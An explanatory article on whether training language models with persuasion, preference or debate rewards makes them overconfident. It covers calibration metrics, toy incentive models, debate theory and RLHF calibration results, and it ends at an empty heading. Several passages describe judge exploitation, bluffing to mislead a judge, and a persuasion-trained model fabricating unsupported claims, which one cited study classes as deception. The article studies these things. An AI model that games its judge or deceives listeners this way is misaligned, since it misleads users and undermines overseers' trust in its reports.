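# Does training language models to win arguments make them overconfident?

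## What calibration is and what a win signal rewards

A language model is a program that continues a text by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers first fit it to a large body of writing, then train it further with rewards. The model produces an answer, a person or a program scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score often depends on whether the answer pleases or convinces somebody, such as a rater who compares two replies, a listener who may change their mind, or a judge who hears two sides. Developers like such rewards because they work even when nobody can check the answer. But an answer can convince partly by sounding sure, so training on these rewards may make a model overconfident. That would be a failure of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

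Suppose a user asks a model what year London's first underground railway opened. The model could reply "The answer is 1863" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1863." Both give the right date. But if the model gets questions of this kind right only about six times in ten, the hedged reply is better calibrated, because a reader who takes the unhedged one at face value will trust the model's other dates just as much, and about four in ten of those will be wrong.

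A judge might still prefer the flat reply. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, which predict which answer people would prefer, on pairs with this wording. They argue that a competent reward model should rank a flat correct answer first, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and a flat wrong one. All five preferred flat wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer began with the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

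These were small models, with at most eight billion parameters, and size seems to matter. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports a similar test of language models as judges. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of one set of correct answers when they were worded neutrally, but 47.8% when they expressed doubt. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% and 91.8%, respectively.

The evidence on human judges is mixed. In that same work, people who judged correctness ignored the hedges. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found instead that crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors in assertive texts, and that ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68. The material may explain the difference. The first group judged items with clearly right and wrong answers, while the second judged summaries, product descriptions and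 how-to guides, where checking a fact takes effort. The bias is mostly against expressed doubt, since emphasis does not seem to help. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and emphatic ones 0.82, and human raters also slightly preferred the plain ones.

Outside training, listeners can correct that bias later. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites research in which confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once they prove wrong. A judge who scores an answer once and never learns whether it was right has no reason to lower the score.

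### Measuring calibration

Calibration is a property of many answers taken together. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the usual definition, which is that a fraction *p* of the answers a model gives with confidence *p* are correct. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be right. A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy on average. Measuring calibration or overconfidence requires a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct.

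The common summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) credits to Naeini and colleagues. One sorts *N* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

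Here $B_m$ is a group, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in it, acc the share of them that are correct, and conf their average confidence. Take ten answers in two groups:

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8 | 6 | 75% | 15 points |
| 40% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14. Average confidence over the ten answers is 80% and accuracy is 70%, so the model is overconfident by 10 points on average. The ECE is larger than 0.10 because it counts the size of each gap regardless of direction, and the model was underconfident in the 40% group. The ECE also depends on how the answers are grouped. If all ten go into a single group, it falls to 0.10 with no change in the model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers rarely justify their choice of groups.

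If the model instead reports 70% for each of the ten answers and seven are right, its ECE is zero, but the number no longer helps anyone pick out the three mistakes. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a more extreme case, in which a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and reports 50% each time has a perfect ECE, even though its answers are useless. A model can also be accurate but badly calibrated. If it gets 95 of 100 answers right and reports 60% for each, its ECE is 0.35. If it gets 90 right and reports 100% for each, the ten wrong answers have the same reported confidence as the right ones.

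The constant 70% does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for the constant 70% and about 0.60 for the ten answers in the table. If training pushed every confidence in the table up by five points, the ECE would rise from 0.14 to 0.17 and the AUROC would not change. A developer could undo that damage by subtracting the five points, but lost separation is much harder to restore.

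### Tone, confidence, and recognition of support

People call a model overconfident for at least three different faults, and a training method might cause one of them without the others.

Assertive tone is wording that conveys certainty without giving a number. It is a poor guide to the model's internal certainty. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.064 between that certainty and the assertiveness of the model's text, as rated by an automatic scorer. The scorer agreed reasonably well with human readers (0.55).

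*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests, on 13 models and 11 datasets, whether each model uses hedges consistently, even if it uses them in its own way. Liu and Cohan estimated the confidence behind a sentence by sampling more answers to the same question and measuring the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged these estimates for each phrase, such as "I think" or "it is likely". The averages were close together, although the confidence behind individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The order of the phrases seemed fairly stable across datasets, but for most models much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the rank correlation for Qwen3-32B dropped from 0.88 to 0.27. Readers can therefore learn something about a model's confidence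 from whether it hedges, but rather little more from which hedge it uses.

Confidence in the narrower sense is a number, and there are two common ways to measure it. Stated confidence is the probability or score a model writes when asked, and token probability is the probability its output distribution assigns to the answer. The two can disagree. Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three sets of factual questions and found that stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the output distribution, which they had to estimate by repeated sampling. A report that training "hurt calibration" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which measure became less calibrated.

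Both depend on the model's ability to recognize which of its own claims have support. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) test this ability in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Their models argue historical criminal cases from a fixed list of evidence, so an auditing model can pick out claims that the list does not support. The researchers then show the arguing model one of its fabricated claims together with the evidence, and ask whether the claim is true. They call the fabrication deception if the model rejects the claim, and hallucination if the model accepts it. They ask the question both on its own and in the middle of the argument, with the earlier conversation restored, because a model might recognize a fabrication in one setting and miss it in the other.

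The remedy depends on the fault. If only the model's tone has changed, a user can ask for a probability, and if its probabilities are uniformly too high, a developer can rescale them. Neither step helps when the model no longer distinguishes claims it made up from documented facts, because it has no accurate estimate to report.

### How four kinds of training produce a reward

Preference training begins with comparisons. People, or another model, look at two replies to the same prompt and choose one. Developers then fit a reward model *R*, which turns a prompt *x* and a reply *y* into a single score. As Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) set out in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, the fitting minimizes the average of

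$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x, y_c) - R(x, y_r)\bigr)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen reply, $y_r$ the rejected one, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the chosen reply's score pulls ahead. After that the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high scorers more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on the pairs themselves and skips the separate reward model.

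The loss has no term for truth or confidence. Each affects training only as far as it influenced the person choosing between replies. Factual errors seem to influence people weakly. Hosking and colleagues found that they lowered overall ratings far less than refusals to answer did. Leng and colleagues tested stated confidence by taking identical replies and appending a high confidence score (7 to 10) to one copy and a low score (0 to 3) to the other. The reward models consistently favored the high-confidence copy, even when people had rejected the reply. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally contain no explicit confidence scores, so a reward model has had little chance to learn that only good answers should have high scores.

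Single-advocate training, which some papers call consultancy, has no opponent. Its win signal rewards the model for convincing a judge or listener, whether or not the claim is true. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, the model plays a prosecutor who addresses a juror, played by another model, over three turns. After each turn, the juror reports a probability of conviction. The reward is the juror's final probability minus the initial one, plus a small term for correct formatting, so moving a juror from 0.1 to 0.8 earns 0.7 before the formatting term. The formula does not include the evidence list or whether the accused is guilty.

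Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, use a milder form of win signal. Their model, in a role named Alice, answers a mathematics problem, and a weaker model votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of favorable votes. Alice chooses its own answer, so it can win by solving the problem, whereas the prosecutor has to press for conviction whatever the evidence.

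Debate training, proposed by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in 2018, adds an opponent. In the version that Kenton and colleagues tested, a second player, Bob, critiques Alice's solution, and the judge reads both the solution and the critique before voting. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25; in general, she receives *r* and he receives 1 − *r*. A single model plays both roles and learns from both. The main attraction of the method is that Bob's critique can alert the judge to a mistake it would have missed alone. But the judge still has no answer key and cannot read either player's private reasoning. Bob also has no incentive to concede when Alice is right, because he gains only from votes against her.

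In verifiable-reward training, a program compares the final answer with a known result and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Kenton and colleagues ran this as an upper benchmark for the other two. The wording of an answer can't affect the reward, but the reward doesn't encourage calibration. A lucky guess scores the same as a proof, flawed reasoning isn't penalized if the final answer matches, and "I don't know" gets the same zero as a mistake. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense relay the same criticism of ordinary benchmarks, under which guessing always beats abstaining. If calibration gets worse after training on a win signal, the win signal may be the cause, or reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward might have had the same effect. Comparing the trained model only with the untrained one can't distinguish these explanations, but a comparison with verifiable-reward training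 helps.

In these basic forms, none of the four rewards compares the model's probability with the outcome. A proper scoring rule does this, and its average reward is highest when the model reports what it believes. Under the three rewards that rely on a rater, listener or judge, the model's confidence affects the reward through the text the judge reads. A judge who penalizes hedging pushes the model to state claims without qualification. An opponent who exposes overclaiming could push it the other way, if the judge takes the criticism into account. If the judge makes systematic mistakes, the model can also learn to exploit them, raising its reward without improving its answers. This is called judge exploitation.

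Experiments can settle whether win signals worsen calibration when someone can check the answers, as in mathematics, trivia or a trial with a fixed list of evidence. They can also show whether any damage affects the model's tone, its confidence or its ability to recognize unsupported claims.

Many uses of a persuasive model have no such check. An open moral question is one on which informed and reasonable people still disagree, such as whether it is wrong to eat animals. Nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, so we cannot compute an ECE, and what calibration would mean is itself debatable. We can still ask how the same rewards would change a model's answers, and in particular whether a model that had learned to win would present the question as settled. Kenton and colleagues, whose experiments cover only mathematics, warn that in subjective domains an LLM judge may be substantially worse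 at telling persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

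## What theory predicts about confidence under a win signal

A reward pushes a model toward overconfidence if it peaks at a confidence level above the model's true chance of being right. A proper scoring rule peaks at that chance, but a win signal usually peaks at a different level, which depends on how the judge treats confident claims that turn out to be wrong.

### A reward that peaks at the true probability

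Suppose a model's answer has a chance *p* of being right, and the model states a confidence *c*. The Brier score is the squared difference between *c* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tian and colleagues report it alongside the ECE. A lower Brier score is better, so we can turn it into a reward by subtracting it from 1. The average reward is then

$$p\bigl[1-(1-c)^2\bigr] + (1-p)\bigl[1-c^2\bigr] = 1 - p(1-p) - (c-p)^2$$

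Only the last term contains *c*, and it reduces the reward least when *c* = *p*. If the answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, stating 1 earns 0.70, and stating 0.5 earns 0.75. If the model misjudges *p*, it will state the wrong number, but a better estimate would earn more, so training also favors better estimates.

Checking answers against the truth isn't enough to get this result. If we replace the squared difference with the absolute difference, the average reward becomes 1 − *p* + (2*p* − 1)*c*, which is a straight line in *c*. For any *p* above one half, the line slopes upward, so a model that is 70% sure does best by claiming certainty. Squaring works because each further step away from *p* lowers the average reward by more than the one before.

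### A reward for confidence and a cost for exposure

The judge who provides the win signal may like confident claims, but sometimes learns that one is false. The following toy model is not from a published paper, and its numbers are illustrations rather than estimates.

Stating a claim with confidence *c* earns *b*·*c* with the judge. If the claim is wrong, someone exposes it with probability *d*, and exposure costs *k*·*c*, so bolder mistakes cost more. The claim is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, which makes the average reward

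$$bc - (1-p)\,d\,k\,c = c\,\bigl[\,b - (1-p)\,d\,k\,\bigr]$$

This is another straight line in *c*, so the best *c* is 1 if the bracket is positive and 0 if it is negative. The reward therefore gives no specific incentive to set *c* equal to *p*.

One might suspect that the all-or-nothing result is an accident of the linear cost. With a cost of *k*·*c*² the average reward is *bc* − (1 − *p*)*dkc*², and its slope reaches zero at

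$$c = \frac{b}{2(1-p)\,d\,k}$$

with a ceiling of 1. Take *b* = 0.2, *k* = 1 and *p* = 0.7:

| Chance of exposure *d* | Slope with linear cost | Best *c*, linear cost | Best *c*, squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.07 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The squared cost gives more moderate answers, and at *d* = 0.5 it comes close to the honest 0.7, but only by coincidence. At *d* = 0.48 the best *c* is almost exactly 0.7 for a claim with a 70% chance of being right; it is 1 for a claim with a 90% chance and about 0.42 for one with a 50% chance. The Brier reward avoids this because its bonus for confidence, 2*pc* when the square is expanded, shrinks as the claim becomes less likely to be true, while the judge's bonus is *bc* whether the claim is true or false.

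As *d* falls to zero, *c* goes to 1 under both costs. Something worse than a uniform rise in confidence happens on the way. With the linear cost and *d* = 0.9, full confidence pays for claims with at least a 78% chance of being right, and no confidence pays for the rest. The stated numbers are badly calibrated, but a reader can still use them to pick out the safer claims. Once *d* drops to 0.2, full confidence pays even for a claim that is certainly false. Every claim then has the same confidence, and the separation between good and bad claims is gone. (With the squared cost this happens at *d* = 0.1.)

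This result depends heavily on the assumption that the penalty for an exposed error grows with *c*. If the judge instead penalizes every exposed error equally, however cautiously the model worded it, the penalty discourages doubtful claims but gives the model no reason to hedge the claims it does make, and the best *c* is again 1.

The toy model also assumes that nobody discredits a true claim. If a critic does so with probability *f*, the slope with the linear penalty becomes *b* − *k*[(1 − *p*)*d* + *pf*]. If attacks on true claims succeed as often as attacks on false ones, *f* equals *d* and the slope is *b* − *dk*, which doesn't depend on *p*. At *d* = 0.5 the slope is −0.3, so the language model does best by hedging every claim, even those that are almost certainly true. A strong critic would therefore make the language model underconfident if the judge can't tell good criticism from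 bad, which is also a failure of calibration.

### Sharpening with no change of wording

The exposure model concerns confidence that a judge can see, such as a stated number or an assertive tone. Token probability can rise even if the wording of every answer stays the same, because training changes how often the model gives each answer.

Reinforcement learning usually combines the reward with a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is a weight β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Write π(*y*) for the trained model's probability of answer *y* and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ for the reference model's. Training then maximizes

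$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. The probabilities must add up to 1, so we attach a multiplier λ to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each π(*y*) to zero:

$$R(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

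Solving for π(*y*), and moving everything that is the same for all answers into one constant, gives

$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant cancels when we compare two answers, so the new odds are the old odds times exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their rewards. Suppose the reference model gives one answer 60% of the time and the other 40%, so the odds are 1.5, and the judge's reward is 0.2 higher for the first. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 7.4, and the probabilities become about 92% and 8%. At β = 0.05, the factor is about 55, and the probabilities become about 99% and 1%.

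These values of β are in the usual range. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies the stability of such training, describes penalties of 0.1 or less as standard. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, cite 0.001 as common, and calculate that a reward gap of 0.1 would then make one of two initially equally likely answers about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. To predict the amount of sharpening, a developer needs the ratio of the reward scale to β.

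Whether the sharper model is overconfident depends on which answers the reward favors. Suppose the model splits 60/40 on a large set of questions and its more common answer is right 60% of the time, so it starts out calibrated. If the judge always prefers the more common answer by 0.2, the model at β = 0.1 ends up giving that answer with 92% probability. That answer is still right on only 60% of the questions, so its token probability is 32 points too high. If the judge instead prefers the right answer by 0.2, the same formula makes the model underconfident, because its more probable answer is now right on every question but has an average probability of only about 88%.

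The more favorable result assumes that training reaches the optimum on each question. In practice, the model may learn to commit to one answer without learning which answer is right on new questions. Verifiable-reward training also carries this risk because it too rewards some answers more than others.

A perfect reward model wouldn't remove the problem. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, imagine a pair of answers of which 51% of raters prefer the first. Maximizing reward with no penalty leads the model to give that answer every time. In the standard model of preferences, a 51/49 split corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.04. With a penalty of weight β for departing from an evenly divided reference model, the optimal split is 51/49 at β = 1, 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01. Tian and colleagues also say that the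 objective favors concentrating probability on the most preferred answers over matching how often each answer occurs.

For answers with equal rewards, the formula leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, but actual training may not. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that models that can't represent the ideal distribution exactly tend to collapse onto a few winning answers at small β, because a model can easily learn to repeat one winner. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing average reward, and that the KL penalty only opposes it.

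If the reward gap in favor of the model's usual answer were the same on every question, that answer's log-odds would rise by the same amount everywhere, and developers could undo the sharpening by rescaling. Judges are unlikely to be so uniform. At β = 0.1, an answer that starts at 60% and has a persuasive advantage of 0.3 rises to 97%, while an answer that starts at 80% with no advantage stays at 80%. The less reliable answer now has the higher probability, and no single adjustment can restore their original order.

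### Two players and a judge who leans toward emphasis

An opponent might seem to discipline a model that overclaims, but an opponent can also make emphasis harder to give up. Suppose Alice and Bob have equally good arguments, and the judge leans slightly toward whichever of them sounds surer. Each cell shows Alice's chance of winning and then Bob's, again with numbers chosen for illustration:

| | Bob hedges | Bob is emphatic |
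|---|---|---|
| **Alice hedges** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| **Alice is emphatic** | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Emphasis raises Alice's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6 if Bob hedges, and from 0.4 to 0.5 if he is emphatic. The same holds for Bob, so emphasis is a dominant strategy, meaning that each player does better with it whatever the other does. Both become emphatic, and each wins half the time, as when both hedged. The players are no worse off, since their chances always add up to 1, but the judge no longer learns anything from a hedge, and anyone who later uses the trained model is also worse off.

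A win-or-lose payoff can add to this. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) points out that a player who is behind in such a game has reason to gamble, possibly by misleading the judge. Suppose an honest argument would certainly score 0.4 against the opponent's 0.6, while a bluff has a 30% chance of scoring 0.7 and otherwise scores 0.1. The honest argument always loses, so a player rewarded only for winning does better by bluffing. If the reward were the score itself, the honest argument would be the better choice, because the bluff averages only 0.28.

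The emphasis game assumes that the judge never learns to discount emphasis. A fully rational judge who knew that both players were always emphatic would ignore emphasis, and the advantage of 0.1 would vanish. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) analyze competitive debate with such a judge. They treat it as a cheap-talk game, in which sending a message carries no penalty, and show that it has a "babbling" equilibrium, where the messages carry no information about the truth and the judge does no better than without the debate. This is a worst case, and they accept that informative equilibria also exist and that earlier experiments seem to have reached them. Their result shows that competition alone does not guarantee an informative debate. They also note that real judges, who are not ideal reasoners, can end up worse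 off than with no debate.

A rational listener also limits what single-advocate training can reward. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) builds on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory in which the listener knows how the speaker chooses messages. Averaged over everything the speaker might say, the listener's belief afterwards must equal the belief beforehand, so messages that lower it must balance those that raise it. In the courtroom experiments of Wei and colleagues, the prosecutor's reward was the change in a juror's probability of conviction. With a rational juror, the average change would be zero whatever the prosecutor's style, so overclaiming would not increase the average reward.

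A speaker rewarded for the verdict need not be candid, even when the listener knows how to interpret its claims. Suppose 30% of defendants are guilty, and a juror convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A prosecutor who declares all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones guilty wins 60% of the cases, but only half of those declarations are true. The juror knows that "guilty" means even odds, but a user who took the word at face value would be misled. The judge in training may be misled too. Cheng and You, for example, hold the listener model fixed while the speaker learns, so the listener can't learn to discount the speaker's claims as they change.

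### The argument that debate favors honesty

The case for debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both players tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game, meaning whenever neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

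In the exposure model, an opponent raises *d*, the probability that a false claim is exposed. To add this to the emphasis game, suppose that emphasis still shifts 0.1 of win probability from one player to the other, that 30% of claims are false, and that exposing an emphatic false claim shifts 0.5 back. Emphasis then gains 0.1 − 0.15*d* on average, so it remains the dominant strategy while *d* is below two thirds, and hedging dominates above that. At *d* = 0.9, a player who switches to emphasis against a hedging opponent wins 46.5% of the time instead of 50%.

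An example from Irving and colleagues shows how an opponent could push *d* close to 1 even if the judge is much weaker than the players. Alice states how many primes there are below a huge limit, which the judge can't check by counting. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these counts is false too. Bob names a half whose count is false, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime. The judge can test that, so Alice can only win by telling the truth at the start.

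A small experiment in the same work gives this some support. Two players, run by a search program, argued about which digit a handwritten image showed, and revealed six pixels between them to an image classifier that acted as the judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% of the time with the players' pixels. The dishonest player had to commit to one false digit in advance. When it could adapt its claim during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the games. The setup favored the honest player, though, because neither player could fake a pixel or sound sure of it. The experiment therefore tested the effect of selective evidence but not of emphasis.

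Irving and colleagues also make several proposals about confidence. Players may choose their positions, and may even argue for the same answer, so nobody has to defend a claim they know to be weak. The judge should reward a player who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. For example, Alice might say that Alaska and Bali are too different for anyone to rank as holiday destinations, and Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. This needs balance, because debate would be useless if pleading ignorance always won. When an argument combines many weak pieces of evidence, the rules can require players to state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak piece only if the stated confidence is too high. This proposal is the closest to the penalty *k*·*c*, because it penalizes overclaiming itself.

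Later theory has strengthened the general case. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that the original argument assumed an honest player able to simulate an exponential number of computing steps, and they give protocols in which a polynomial number is enough. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), the 2025 protocol's soundness guarantee has a weakness because, although each dishonest strategy has a reply that beats it, that reply may depend on the strategy in complicated ways. The 2026 protocol makes honesty a dominant strategy, so a player need not guess what the opponent is doing. In the emphasis game, by contrast, emphasis is dominant. The two results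 differ mainly in their assumptions about the judge.

### Which judge decides the outcome

An opponent exposes an error only if the opponent finds it *and* the judge recognizes it. Suppose the opponent finds 95% of errors but the judge accepts a correct criticism only half the time. Then *d* is about 0.48, well below the two thirds above which hedging is the better strategy in the example above, so both players do best by being emphatic. Even a perfect critic would only raise *d* to 0.5. Irving and colleagues also worry about the judge, because people tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion. Alice might open with a popular falsehood that the judge will keep believing whatever Bob says. The players also need to be about equally strong, or Alice may tell lies that Bob can't refute.

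The judge's voting rule matters as well. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) treats the choice of this rule as the central design problem. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) explains that under the original debate proposal, a judge should automatically vote against a player caught in a lie, but it relaxes this rule for its own debates. The strict rule makes *k* very large, which is good for truthfulness but less clearly good for confidence. Hedging helps a player only if the judge treats a hedged mistake differently from a confident one. If both count as lies, the penalty no longer depends on *c*.

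Even a careful judge will struggle to detect overconfidence from one debate. A single counterexample can refute "this is always true", but it can't show that a stated 90% should have been 70%. Suppose a player makes ten claims at 90% confidence and seven turn out to be right. A perfectly calibrated player would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time, so the judge would need a longer record before concluding that the player overclaims.

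In one kind of debate studied in theory, the judge checks probabilities directly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, describe a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues in which Alice states a probability at each step of a computation and Bob may challenge it. If he does, the judge draws many independent samples of that step and rules against Alice if her number is too far off. In a fairly easy case, where errors in the individual steps carry over at most one for one into the final probability, the tolerance is about a sixth of a percentage point and a challenge requires something like 20 million samples. These figures come from a proof and nobody has tuned them for practice, but a human judge who reads one transcript is very far from being able to run such a check. A wider tolerance would need fewer samples, but it would leave every overstatement smaller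 than the tolerance unpunished. Holland and colleagues study hidden information rather than overconfidence, but they show that a player can use this same slack to lean consistently in one direction and still win.

Most guarantees for debate don't concern confidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, and a design could do very well on that measure even if both players always claimed certainty. For debate training to improve calibration, the judge has to recognize most of the errors that an opponent points out, reject most attacks on true claims, and penalize confident errors more than hedged ones, by enough to outweigh any preference the judge has for confidence. If the judge can't tell whether a criticism is sound, an opponent may still win votes with it, but neither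 those votes nor the level of confidence that wins the most votes will depend on whether the original claim was true.

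## Confidence before and after preference training

Preference training is the easiest of these methods to test for overconfidence, because developers sometimes release versions of a model from before and after it. The earlier version is an important baseline, since a model can be overconfident before anyone rewards it for pleasing a rater. The most detailed before-and-after results show small rises in confidence, often with larger gains in accuracy, so calibration error sometimes fell even as confidence rose. When the reward model's input included the model's stated numerical confidence, that confidence rose further and lost most of its connection with accuracy.

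### Token probabilities become sharper

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, ran an early comparison at Anthropic. They started with models of up to 52 billion parameters that had only learned to predict text. When a multiple-choice question listed its options by letter, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, and calibration generally improved with model size. But calibration got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

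They then looked at a model they had trained further with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its token probabilities appeared very badly calibrated. This did not surprise them, because reinforcement learning sharpens predictions. It also matched an earlier result on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

Temperature is a setting that makes a probability distribution flatter or sharper. A temperature *T* changes the probability $p_i$ of each answer to

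$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

so values of *T* above 1 move probability from the favorite to the other answers. Kadavath and colleagues found that *T* = 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of the RLHF model on three different sets of questions. On a question with two possible answers, this turns a 97% probability into about 80%, and a 90% probability into about 71%.

The answer that started at 97% still has the higher confidence of the two. On two-option questions, temperature never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, so it can't restore differences in confidence that training has erased. Its success here suggests that RLHF had exaggerated the model's confidence but preserved most of the information in it. However, Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing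 the temperature couldn't fix.

Later work found a similar pattern. Tian and colleagues report that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Both Tian and colleagues and Leng and colleagues cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) as evidence that RLHF can harm calibration. OpenAI also reports that post-training improved GPT-4's scores on factuality measures, so better factual performance doesn't guarantee better calibration.

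One temperature may not be enough for every model. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts, so they predict a separate temperature for each token. This improved calibration by over 10 to 50% on three benchmarks compared with earlier corrections. The theory would predict uneven sharpening if the reward favors some answers more strongly than others.

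### Stated confidence in finished models

A user who can't see token probabilities can still ask a model how sure it is. Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on about 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Many developers did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers instead asked each question ten times and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer. For stated confidence, they asked for one answer and a probability in the same response.

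The table gives the ECE for each measure. All five models had been through RLHF.

| Model | TriviaQA, sampled | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, sampled | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, sampled | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
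| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The difference was often small, and on TruthfulQA both measures were far from accurate. Asking for several guesses reduced error more. When ChatGPT gave four possible answers with a probability for each, its error on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065, and GPT-4's fell from 0.201 to 0.056. Tian and colleagues took the idea from a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first consider how they might be wrong.

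These models could apparently report more doubt than their repeated answers showed. Both measurements in the table were made after RLHF, so the table doesn't show whether RLHF harmed stated confidence.

Adjusting the temperature looks less promising in the same experiment. After Tian and colleagues fitted the best temperature for ChatGPT on SciQ, the error in the sampled probabilities was still 0.180, while the error in stated confidence fell to 0.084. Part of the remaining error in the sampled probabilities may come from how they estimated them. If all ten samples agree, the estimate is 100%, and no temperature can lower it. Kadavath and colleagues used the actual token probabilities, so they didn't have this problem.

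### Stated confidence before and after

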